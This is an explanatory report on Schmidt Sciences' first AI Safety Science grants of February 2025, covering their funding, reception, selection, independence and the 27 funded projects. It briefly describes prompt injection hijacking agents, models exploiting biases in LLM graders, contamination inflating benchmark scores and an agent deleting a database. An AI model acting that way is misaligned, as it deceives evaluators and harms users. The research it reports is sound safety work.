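# Schmidt Sciences' First AI Safety Science Grants (February 2025)

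## What did Schmidt Sciences announce, and how was it received?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to fund scientific research. It grew out of an earlier Schmidt philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, and supports work in fields including AI, astrophysics and climate science. On 11 February 2025 it announced 27 research projects on AI safety, the first funded by its new $10 million program, AI Safety Science.

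The projects deal with large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Twelve of the 27 titles on the program's web page, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, contain the word "agent". An AI agent is a system, now usually built around an LLM, that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor, so its mistakes can have effects outside a chat window. Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of Schmidt Sciences' main hopes for the grants was better benchmarks, or at least a better understanding of what benchmark scores mean.

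### The offer and the reasons for it

Schmidt Sciences described the program in a short press release, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The stated goal was to develop practical technical methods for testing and evaluating LLMs, so that the models do less harm, make fewer errors and are less prone to misuse.

Besides the money, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, offered the researchers computing power. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offered access to its models through an API, which lets a researcher's own software send a model thousands of prompts and collect the answers. In a second call for proposals that spring, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences listed high-performance computing, OpenAI API credits, and partnerships it was still arranging with other model developers.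 It gave no dollar value for this support, so how much it added to the value of an award is unknown.

OpenAI was helping researchers test its own products, and one of the recipients, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on its board. Schmidt Sciences mentioned both facts in the release but did not comment on the connection between them.

The organisation also promised to issue further calls and to bring the awardees together in California later in 2025 to present their work to each other and to organisations interested in AI safety. It issued the next call on 13 March 2025, inviting ideas on inference-time compute, the extra computation that newer models use to reason before they answer. Schmidt Sciences now features 20 projects on that subject alongside the original 27.

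Schmidt Sciences explained the need for philanthropic funding in one sentence of the release, saying that current safety benchmarks are limited, funding falls far short of what future risks demand, and university researchers lack the resources to contribute. The program's staff gave more detail on benchmarks in *SAFE-AI* (2024), the research agenda that preceded the awards. They wrote that the scientific basis for building safety benchmarks is rarely clear and that improving models overtake them fast. Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a new model is safe if it outgrows them within months.

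Michael Belinsky, who leads the program, said in the release that philanthropy, commercial labs and governments all underfund the science of AI safety, but he gave no figures. The program's current web page has a fuller version of the argument, which is familiar from the economics of public goods. The leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they earn less from foundational work than from better products, especially when the benefits are widely shared or arrive late. Somebody without a product to sell therefore has to pay for it. This is a decent case for charitable funding, though it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is.

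Professors could not build leading models with these grants, so access to somebody else's models mattered a great deal. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025), an article for the University of Illinois, quoted a January 2024 Wall Street Journal piece in which Eric Schmidt wrote that many LLMs take more than $100 million to develop. The whole AI Safety Science program came to about a tenth of that, split 27 ways.

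The announcement made the program sound much bigger than its funding. Stu Feldman, the chief scientist and president of Schmidt Sciences, called the program "a movement to energize the scientific community into action".

### How much money, and for whom

The first cohort of 27 projects seems to have received the full $10 million and slightly more. The release gives that figure only in its headline, where it describes the program and not the grants, and the program was already planning further calls, so it could well have kept back part of its budget. But a week after the announcement, the website of AI2050, the Schmidts' fellowship scheme for AI researchers, carried the headline "Schmidt Sciences awards $10 million for AI safety research". On 30 July, in a release about a different fund, Schmidt Sciences (2025) said the 27 projects had received "more than $10 million".

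Ten million dollars across 27 projects averages about $370,000 each. The later wording is "more than" $10 million, so that average is a minimum. The announcement, the program's page and the universities' news pages about their own winners don't give amounts for individual projects.

One circulating figure for the maximum, $500,000, has a weak source. It comes from *Eric Schmidt Funds $10 Million A.I. Safety Research Initiative*, an article with no named author on the finance and cryptocurrency site COINTURK FINANCE. The article quotes Belinsky and one of the grantees, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, without identifying the interviewer. It looks like a rewrite of Alexandra Tremayne-Pengelly's Observer article of 18 February 2025, "Eric Schmidt's $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety", but that is an inference from the resemblance between them, which includes the full stops in "A.I."

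No Schmidt Sciences document confirms or rules out the reported limit of $500,000 per project for the first cohort. The SAFE-AI agenda contains no limit on awards. The second call offered up to $500,000 per project for work lasting 12 to 18 months. This is some support for the reported figure, but funders can change their limits between rounds. If the figure originated with the Observer, it wasn't taken from the second call by mistake, because that call opened more than three weeks after the article.

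The total is also consistent with a maximum of $500,000 per grant. Twenty-seven grants of that size would have cost $13.5 million, but the total was about $10 million, so the average award was roughly three quarters of the maximum and a fair number of teams must have received clearly less than $500,000. For comparison, the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, in *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), reported a second-round grant of $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan for a study of motivated reasoning in LLMs. The $500,000 maximum is therefore plausible for the first cohort but unconfirmed.

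The nearest comparison for Schmidt Sciences' average grant of $370,000 is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences. In 2025 the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced 11 new grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). They averaged at least $450,000, somewhat more than Schmidt's. The AI Safety Fund had asked for work on specific dangers and tools, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, and much of its money went to companies and independent research groups such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI. AI Safety Science instead sought general principles of testing that would outlast the current generation of models, and wanted them mostly from academics.

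AI2050 is the larger Schmidt commitment to AI by a wide margin, with $125 million pledged by the Schmidts over five years. It funds people, while AI Safety Science funds projects. Its theme is how AI might benefit humanity by 2050, and safety is only part of that. For example, 2025 fellow Philip Torr plans an AI "co-historian" to help scholars weigh evidence about the past, according to the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*.

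The 28 AI2050 fellows in the 2025 cohort shared more than $18 million, or about $640,000 each. That is far more than the average safety grant, but the University of Cambridge reported that the money runs over three years, so each fellow gets a little over $210,000 a year. The previous cohort, which Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced two months before the safety grants, had 25 fellows and up to $12 million over two years, or about $240,000 a year each. If the first safety grants ran for 12 to 18 months, as the second round's did, the average project got between $250,000 and $370,000 a year, which is more than an AI2050 fellow. But Schmidt Sciences did not state the duration of the first grants in its announcement, and if they ran for two years, the average project got no more per year than a fellow.

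Larger grants soon followed. In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which planned grants of up to $1.3 million per project. When UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, it put the total support at £27 million. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences ran the applications for a joint $10 million call on the safety of interacting AI agents, with a top award of $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The announced total was the same as in February 2025, but the maximum award was twice the one reported then.

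### Paris

Schmidt Sciences announced the grants on the second and last day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The release has a New York dateline and no mention of the summit. The timing may have been deliberate or coincidental.

Either way, it was an awkward week for AI safety. Earlier summits in the series had centred on safety, but in Paris, Rob Reich of Stanford University saw "a major shift" from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). The American vice president, JD Vance, opened his speech with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration, but the news was mostly about the United States and the United Kingdom, which refused, according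 to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. CSIS put the AI investment that France secured at more than €109 billion. By comparison, $10 million for safety research was small and very unlikely to lead the news.

A different project backed by Eric Schmidt did get noticed there. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), of which he was a founding partner, aims to give companies free software for detecting child sexual abuse material. Jackson reported in *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* that it had raised over $27 million, and Reich called it the summit's bright spot. The Stanford participants also discussed who should fund AI safety and how, but did not mention the 27 grants.

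Schmidt Sciences later dropped the word "safety" from the program's name. It still used "AI Safety Science" in its release of 30 July 2025, but by 2 April 2026 the Tech Policy Lab was describing Caliskan's grant as a "2025 Science of Trustworthy AI award". Oregon State University sent its staff a call with a May 2026 deadline under the title *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. There is little evidence that the change was part of the retreat Reich described, although the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. Schmidt Sciences gives no reason for the new name on the program's page, where it still discusses safety throughout and refers to a newer research agenda titled "Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World".

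### Press and university reception

The first major newspaper story to mention the grants focused on Eric Schmidt's warning about open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Schmidt spoke to the Financial Times around the time of the summit, and on 12 February the paper published Melissa Heikkilä's article under a headline about open-source AI and the rivalry with China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model the month before, while most of the leading American models were closed. Heikkilä also reported the 27 projects, whose recipients included Kolter and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

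When the story spread to the technology forum Slashdot, the excerpt posted there, *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*, left out the grants. Readers argued about China, Google's record on surveillance and whether it makes sense to publish your blueprints in an arms race. One commenter compared the contest to tulip mania.

In the excerpt, Schmidt told the newspaper that without investment in open models, scientific discovery at western universities would suffer because they might not be able to afford closed ones. This is another form of the release's complaint that academics lack resources. Yet the remedy his foundation had announced that week was access to OpenAI's models, which are closed. The two positions are compatible, since credits help researchers now and open models might help later, but a team that depends on an API can study only what the company lets it access,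 and only while its credits last.

The Observer's 18 February article focused on the grants themselves. If COINTURK FINANCE followed it closely, the Observer emphasized that Schmidt, an investor in AI companies such as Mistral AI and Inflection AI, was now paying for research into the technology's dangers. COINTURK FINANCE also quoted Kang, who hoped that the major labs would use work from his lab and others to test their models properly.

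University coverage was friendly and mostly repeated the release. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reprinted much of it, including Schmidt's statement that AI systems might act against human interests but that "this risk is not inevitable", and added that Kolter was thrilled. Adams's article of 5 March did much the same for Kang and his colleague Bo Li at Illinois, and added some background on Kang's research.

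Few outsiders have given an opinion of the program in this coverage. The people these articles quote about it either work for Schmidt Sciences or hold one of its grants. The Slashdot commenters were hostile to Schmidt himself and his views on China, but did not discuss the grants.

The closest thing to a substantive objection came from Riana Pfefferkorn, another of the Stanford participants in Paris, who wasn't discussing the program itself. She told Stanford HAI that many people at the side events wanted safety funding to cover a broad range of research rather than concentrate on generative AI, which produces text and images. AI Safety Science put all of its first $10 million into work on generative AI. Belinsky's reason, as quoted by COINTURK FINANCE, was that he wanted to solve the problems of the systems people use today, not those of outdated models such as GPT-2. That explains why the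 money went to current LLMs rather than old ones, but it does little to answer someone who thinks other kinds of AI need the money more.

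## How were the 27 projects selected?

Schmidt Sciences has published almost nothing about how it chose the projects, though it has published a fair amount about what it wanted to fund. It set out those aims in the SAFE-AI agenda, a five-page draft from September 2024, about five months before it announced the awards.

### The SAFE-AI agenda

SAFE-AI stands for "Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI". Schmidt Sciences acknowledged in the agenda that "AI safety" has no settled definition and that there is no agreement on which safety properties an LLM should have. The staff then narrowed the subject mostly to testing, and to current LLMs, AI agents, groups of agents, and models that handle speech, code or images as well as text.

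The staff set out two themes. The first was how to build benchmarks from principles. Researchers often write questions that look relevant, which makes it hard to tell what a good score implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The staff hoped people could design tests based on a better understanding of how data and training produce that behaviour. The second was how to keep these methods from becoming outdated as the technology changes.

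Nine research questions followed, in three groups. In the group on assurance, the staff asked how confident a user can be that a system is safe, and whether statistics or metrology, the science of measurement, could quantify that confidence. Researchers can already guarantee some simple properties but not complex ones. For instance, they can guarantee that a small change to an image won't change how a model classifies it. The staff also said companies rely on intuition to set the thresholds at which a measured capability should cause concern, and they wanted a better basis for them. Finally, they asked how to detect test set contamination, where a model can score well from memory because its training data includes benchmark questions. Contamination is harder to detect if the training data contains a paraphrase of the question.

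The agenda included questions about generalizability, because a result that holds for only one model is of little use. These covered whether tests on small or open models reveal anything about the largest models or next year's, and what a proof that one agent is safe implies about a large group of agents. The staff were doubtful about rankings in which two models compete and a judge picks the better answer, because each comparison reduces two very complicated systems to a single bit of information.

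The remaining questions were about automated testing, which the staff thought was the only way to keep up. Testing an agent requires a sandbox, a closed environment realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would on the open internet, but where it can't do any damage. Developers also use LLMs to grade other LLMs, and the graders have biases that a model can learn to exploit. The most ambitious question was whether researchers could automate testing entirely.

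A second, more applied category covered evaluations of problems, such as inaccuracy, defamation, deception and leaks of private information, that keep LLMs out of fields like education and healthcare.

Schmidt Sciences would not fund red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), whether done by people or software, because its staff considered it engineering rather than basic science. They left ethics, policy and governance to other grants. They also excluded conventional formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, because they doubted it could establish anything interesting about the largest LLMs and because the British research agency ARIA already planned to fund it. They excluded new methods for making models safer, although they expected some to emerge from the funded work anyway. They gave no reason for excluding catastrophic risk, including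 biological weapons, cybersecurity capabilities and AI systems that copy themselves, which many people who worry about AI would have made the top priority.

The agenda has no rules on eligibility, budgets, project length or review, and no deadline. It describes what Schmidt Sciences was interested in, but not how to apply.

### Did the funded projects fit the agenda?

Some of the projects fit very well, judging by the titles Schmidt Sciences lists. "Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination" takes up the contamination question almost word for word and approaches it by studying a model's internal workings. "Robust LLM-based Scoring of Agent Alignment" matches the question about LLM graders just as closely.

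"Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity" is harder to reconcile with the agenda, because building benchmarks was central to it but cybersecurity capabilities were excluded. "Formal Verification of Software" seems to be allowed, despite its resemblance to an excluded topic. The staff had ruled out trying to prove things about LLMs, but the title suggests the different and much older problem of proving things about software, perhaps including software that LLMs write.

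Of the exclusions, the one on new safety methods seems to have been enforced least strictly. At least five of the 27 titles mention a remedy, with words such as "mitigating", "defending" and "eliminating". Most of these also mention some measurement, so the remedies may be the by-products that the staff had expected. Or the staff may have changed their minds about the scope before they made the awards, since they had called the agenda a draft and said they would revisit the exclusions. In its March 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences gave the program's goal as "testing, evaluating, and improving" the safety of LLMs and excluded only red-teaming by humans.

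### What is known about the process

The only first-hand description of the application process comes from Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, who won a grant. He works on prompt injection, in which text hidden in material that an AI agent reads makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. In *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, part of Schmidt Sciences' 2025 impact report, he said that "pushback, comments and questions from the organization" during the application had helped him think about the problem.

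At least one applicant, Tramèr, had to defend his ideas before he got the money, which makes it less likely that Schmidt Sciences simply gave grants to famous researchers. But he did not say whether the questions came from staff or outside experts, or whether other applicants faced similar questions. He is also a satisfied grantee speaking in his funder's own publication, and a rejected applicant might remember the pushback differently.

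It is unclear whether anyone could apply. Schmidt Sciences says in its *FAQs*, which cover all its programs, that it seeks out opportunities itself and does not accept unsolicited proposals, but that it also posts open calls. Under that policy, the first applicants either answered a public call or were invited. The staff addressed "proposers" in the agenda, and Schmidt Sciences promised "additional calls for proposals" in the February release, which suggests that there had already been one. But a call can go to a private list of researchers, so neither phrase shows that the call was public.

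Schmidt Sciences has not said in the agenda, the release or the program's page how many people applied, who reviewed the proposals, what criteria they used or who made the final decision. The number of applicants matters most for judging the result, because it would show how selective the program was.

Schmidt Sciences' general policy on indirect costs probably applied to these grants. Under that policy, it doesn't pay for a university's indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, unless the award agreement allows it, and then it pays no more than 10% of the award. This leaves more of each grant for research, but the university has to cover the rest of its overheads from other sources.

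### How other rounds compare

The British-led Alignment Project has been much more open about its selection. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

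By these figures, about one applicant in eight reached the shortlist and more than half of those won, so most rejections came at the first stage. Nobody can calculate the same rates for the 27 projects. The British announcement was still only a partial disclosure, because it did not name the reviewers or the members of the moderation board.

Schmidt Sciences has disclosed more about its selection process with each call. For the 2025 round on inference-time compute, applicants first sent an expression of interest of up to 500 words, and the staff invited some of them to submit full proposals. Schmidt Sciences published five criteria, including novelty, the applicant's track record, and the likelihood that the work would "truly move the needle". Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply, and they did not need an American partner.

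Awards from that round include Caliskan's grant at the University of Washington and one to Atlas Wang. Wang's team wants to remove sensitive knowledge from a model's reasoning as well as from its final answers, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

For the 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call, Schmidt Sciences said for the first time that external reviewers would evaluate proposals alongside its staff. It also listed common reasons proposals fail, including proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to measure. The staff had found the same fault across the whole field in 2024. The grants are larger too, and Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger of the two tiers.

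The joint call on the safety of interacting agents followed in June 2026, with Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA among the partners. According to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants had to show that commercial interests were unlikely to solve their problem. Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects one year at a time, and further money depends on progress. Companies may take part but not lead. The scope is much narrower than in the first round. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for the call, excludes the safety of single agents, including defences against prompt injection, which the organisation funded in 2025.

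| Call | Award size | Project length | Who reviews | Awards announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 27 |
| Inference-time compute, March 2025 | Up to $500,000 | 12–18 months | Not stated | 20 listed |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | 1–3 years | Staff and external reviewers | None found |
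| Joint multi-agent call, June 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1–2 years | The funders | None found |

Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on its own 2026 call by summer, so the decisions, or at least their announcement, seem to be late. The partners in the joint call had promised decisions for autumn.

The first round did not necessarily use any of these procedures. The 2025 call opened only a month after Schmidt Sciences announced the 27 projects, so the first round may well have worked in a similar way, but the staff may equally have designed the call's two stages because the first round had gone badly. The number of applications has probably changed as well. Schmidt Sciences (2026) now reviews thousands of proposals a year and says it may use AI tools to help evaluate them.

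### Independence

The program's links with the AI industry deserve a closer look. OpenAI offered model access, Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Eric Schmidt has invested in AI companies.

There is no public evidence that Kolter or OpenAI helped to choose the projects, which would be a serious problem given Kolter's position. The release lists him as a recipient, and giving researchers free use of its models doesn't by itself give OpenAI a say in who they are. The credits could still have a subtler effect by making OpenAI's models cheaper to study than other developers' models. In the second call, Schmidt Sciences encouraged work on the full range of available reasoning models, and the partnerships it was arranging with other developers would help reduce this effect.

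People have questioned Schmidt's influence before, in government. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, recounts a Politico investigation into his funding of fellows through the Federation of American Scientists during the Biden administration. According to this account, some officials called them "Schmidt fellows" and felt that he was paying for them to increase his political power. A White House spokesperson denied that he had any control or influence over policy. The dispute wasn't about research grants, so it explains why someone might be suspicious but isn't evidence about the 27 projects.

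The agenda also overlapped with Schmidt's interests as an investor in AI companies, but that doesn't show that his investments shaped it. It left out catastrophic risk and governance, and its applied part aimed to remove obstacles to the wider use of LLMs, which would benefit AI investors. Wider use would also benefit others, such as hospitals, and the staff gave scientific or practical reasons for most of what they excluded.

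The list of recipients offers some reassurance that they weren't picked to flatter the AI industry. Those named in the release work at universities and at Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, and the grant-search site Granted AI lists others at Berkeley, Ohio State, Johns Hopkins and elsewhere. Their views of AI also differ. Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology.

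Other funders have tried to separate funding from grant decisions. AI companies provide much of the money for the AI Safety Fund, but the Meridian Institute administers it independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In the 2026 joint call, by contrast, Google DeepMind is one of the partners that consider applications together, which gives a leading AI developer a documented role in selection. OpenAI had no such documented role in the first cohort.

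Publishing selection figures doesn't remove such questions. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences named both Kolter and Bengio as members of its advisory board. LawZero then won one of the 60 grants. The board's stated job is to guide strategy, not to choose grant recipients, and nothing suggests that Bengio was involved in the award. But UK AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had handled the connection.

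A conflict-of-interest policy would normally cover cases like these. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety research, has published its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, with sections on conflicts in investigating grants and on staff members' personal investments. Schmidt Sciences' nearest public equivalent is its *Professional Ethics & Code of Conduct Policy*, last updated in March 2026, more than a year after the first awards. It requires grantees, advisers and outside reviewers to be honest, maintain confidentiality and avoid conduct that could bring Schmidt Sciences into disrepute, but it has no rule about declaring a financial interest or stepping aside from a decision. Employees are covered instead by their employment agreements, which may contain strict rules on conflicts, but outsiders cannot check.

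## Who received the grants, and for what research?

Schmidt Sciences has published the titles of all 27 projects and the names of the researchers behind 25 of them, but not side by side. The program's current page lists titles without names. Granted AI copied what seems to be an earlier version of the page, with names and institutions for 25 projects and only titles for the other two.

The lists of names and titles are in the same order. The names run alphabetically from Sanjeev Arora to Ziang Xiao, and for 16 of the 25 projects, a description from Schmidt Sciences or a university fits the title in the same position. The other nine can only be matched by position, which is fairly safe because the confirmed matches leave little room for error. For example, David Krueger's and Bo Li's projects are 13th and 15th on both lists, which leaves only one title for Anna Leshinskaya, who comes between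 them. The longest unconfirmed stretch is four projects, from Arvind Narayanan's to Dawn Song's.

Narayanan's presumed project is "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". He also co-authored *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which is about the same problem and gives the match some extra support.

Schmidt Sciences does not sort the projects by subject, so the four groups in the table are unofficial. Some projects would fit in two of them.

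| Group | Project | Researchers and institutions | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tests of Compositional Generalization as an "Upper Bound" on AI Safety Risks | Sanjeev Arora, Princeton | Confirmed |
| Measurement | A Meta-analysis Approach to Understanding LM Capabilities | Tatsu Hashimoto, Stanford | Confirmed |
| Measurement | Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination | Zhijing Jin, Toronto; Mrinmaya Sachan, ETH Zürich | Confirmed |
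| Measurement | Adaptive Stress Testing for Automated Unsupervised Large Language Model Testing and Failure Classification | Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford | Confirmed |
| Measurement | Beyond Simple Scaling: A Multi-Dimensional Family of Scaling Laws… | Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford | Confirmed |
| Measurement | What Counts as Contamination? How Generalization Could Confound Evaluation | David Krueger, Cambridge, now Mila | Confirmed |
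| Measurement | BenchCraft: An AI-powered Toolkit to Create Valid and Efficient Benchmarks… | Ziang Xiao, Johns Hopkins; Susu Zhang, Illinois | By order |
| Agents | Unlocking Multi-Agent System Safety with Dynamic Islands of Trust | Eugene Bagdasarian and Shlomo Zilberstein, Massachusetts Amherst | Confirmed |
| Agents | Robust LLM-based Scoring of Agent Alignment | Nicolas Flammarion, EPFL | Confirmed |
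| Agents | Long-Term Safety Behavior of Agents | Matthias Hein, Tübingen; Jonas Geiping, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Confirmed |
| Agents | Multiagent-Based T&E Environment Construction | Bo Li, Illinois | Confirmed |
| Agents | Robustness and Controllability of Language Model-Based Agents… | Karthik Narasimhan, Princeton | Confirmed |
| Agents | Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents | Arvind Narayanan, Princeton | By order |
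| Agents | Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games | Aditi Raghunathan, Aviral Kumar and Andrea Bajcsy, Carnegie Mellon | By order |
| Agents | OpenAgentSafety: Measuring and Mitigating Safety Harms of LLM-based AI Agent Interactions | Maarten Sap and Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon | By order |
| Agents | Exploring AI Safety in Free-Form, Evolutionary Multi-Agent Systems | Dawn Song, Berkeley | By order |
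| Agents | Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks in Multi-Agent Systems | Not found | None |
| Attacks and misuse | Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity | Daniel Kang, Illinois | Confirmed |
| Attacks and misuse | Understanding the Mechanism of Adversarial Transfer Across AI Models | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | Confirmed |
| Attacks and misuse | Evaluating and Defending Multimodal Computer-Use Agents… | Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin, Ohio State | Confirmed |
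| Attacks and misuse | Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses | Florian Tramèr, ETH Zürich | Confirmed |
| Attacks and misuse | Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations | Not found | None |
| Guardrails and values | LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models as a Step Towards a Cautious Scientist AI | Yoshua Bengio, Mila | Confirmed |
| Guardrails and values | Deception & Misinformation: Elicitation and Testing | Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, FAR.AI; Thomas Costello, American University and MIT | By order |
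| Guardrails and values | Mechanistic Cognitive Alignment for Morally Guided Decision-Making | Anna Leshinskaya, UC Irvine | By order |
| Guardrails and values | A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models | Sharon Li, Wisconsin–Madison | By order |
| Guardrails and values | Formal Verification of Software | Evan Miyazono and Alexandre Rademaker, Atlas Computing | By order |

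### The recipients

Of the 25 named projects, 19 were based in the United States, two each in Canada and Switzerland, and one each in Germany and Britain, counting each project by its first-named researcher. Princeton, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had three each. None was based in Asia, Africa or Latin America, although Schmidt Sciences referred in its release to a "collaborative global research community".

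The British project was Krueger's. He has since left Cambridge for the University of Montreal and Mila, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by the research training program MATS. Schmidt Sciences now lists him at Mila. The locations in its grantee profiles are unreliable, though, with "USA" given even for Tramèr, who is in Zürich.

All the leads are academics except those at FAR.AI and Atlas Computing, both nonprofits. The leads range in seniority from Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to Jin, who was a postdoc in Germany about to start as an assistant professor when Schmidt Sciences wrote her profile. At least five others were assistant professors.

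Some of the researchers also work in industry. Zico Kolter chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board and co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI, according to Schmidt Sciences (*Zico Kolter*). Bagdasarian works part-time at Google, and Tramèr co-founded the company Invariant Labs. These roles give the researchers a closer view of commercial systems than most academics get, and a stake in the companies that build or protect those systems.

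Huan Sun leads one of the 27 projects. The headline of Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), "Huan Sun Leads $10M AI Safety Initiative", can make Sun's role look bigger than it is.

### Measurement

Two of the seven measurement projects are about test set contamination, in which a model's training data includes questions from the benchmark used to test it. This can make a weaker model rank above a better one. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of question, and a benchmark has 200 of them. If the model has memorized the answers to 50 from its training data and solves 60% of the other 150, it gets 50 + 90 = 140 right, or 70%. A better model that can solve 65%, and has never seen the questions, ranks below it.

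Anyone who knew which 50 questions had leaked could drop them and recover the true figure of 60%. Outsiders rarely know, because the leading companies don't usually publish their training data.

Jin and Sachan want to distinguish reasoning from memorization, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Zhijing Jin*. Their title mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. They presumably expect recalling an answer to involve different computations from working it out, which would let a researcher detect recall without seeing the training data. A successful detector would flag the 50 leaked questions and not the other 150. It would need access to the model's internals, so credits for OpenAI's API, which returns little more than answers, would not help much.

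Krueger is studying "semantic test set contamination", which Schmidt Sciences describes in *David Krueger* as new and unstudied but doesn't define. Judging by the name, it seems to concern training data that reveals the substance of a test question without its wording. For example, the training data might include a problem with the same structure as a benchmark question but different numbers. A model that then solves the benchmark question has arguably both learned the method and been given the answer. It isn't obvious how similar the problems must be to count as contamination, and a detector that looks for copied text can't settle that.

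Krueger's project also covers tests of how a model tends to behave, which have the same problem. A model trained on a lot of text about one safety test might behave well in situations that resemble that test and badly in others.

Red-teaming puts only a lower bound on a model's risk, because attackers who find ten ways to make it misbehave can't rule out thousands more. Arora wants an upper bound, and plans to build on theories of how LLMs acquire skills and what they know about their own skills, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Sanjeev Arora*. The project's title refers to compositional generalization, the ability to combine skills learned separately. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 1,000 skills make about 166 million possible groups of three. A theory would have to use tests of a small number of combinations to predict which ones a model can manage. A reliable upper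 bound would be very useful, but a single wrong assumption could make it too low, which would be worse than having no bound.

Stanford's three projects are all in this group. Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer, is modifying adaptive stress testing for LLMs, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mykel Kochenderfer*. In this method, an algorithm searches for the most likely ways a system could fail, including less obvious ones that a person might miss. Koyejo works on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. He wants the formulas to account for choices such as the mix of data and the use of synthetic data, and to predict safety as well as performance, according to Schmidt Sciences.

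Of the 16 matches between title and description, Hashimoto's is the loosest. His title describes a meta-analysis of capabilities, while Schmidt Sciences' *Tatsu Hashimoto* describes new metrics for detecting unsafe capabilities as they emerge. The two are compatible, since pooling results from many models is one way to anticipate new capabilities.

### Agents

Bo Li's project deals with how much each extra level of access to a company's AI helps outside testers, which nobody knows exactly. Some testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Others can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word, or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

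According to Adams, Li plans to build a virtual environment in which red-teaming algorithms test models and agents automatically, and to find out what level of access each kind of evaluation needs. If the project succeeds, auditors could tell which types of failure they can find with prompts alone and which they can find only with access to the weights. Companies guard their weights closely, so this could matter in disputes over what inspectors may demand. The SAFE-AI agenda ruled out automated red-teaming, though the staff may have decided that the question about access was the science and the red-teaming only a tool.

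Two Princeton projects are about reliability. Agents need very high reliability because their errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.999% per step, which engineers call "five nines", it would finish 99.9% of the time. Narasimhan is working on the reliability and consistency of agents that write software, especially on potentially catastrophic failures, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Karthik Narasimhan*. An average score can hide such failures. An agent that fixes 95 bugs out of 100 and deletes a database on one of the others scores higher than an agent that fixes 90 and does no damage, even though it is worse.

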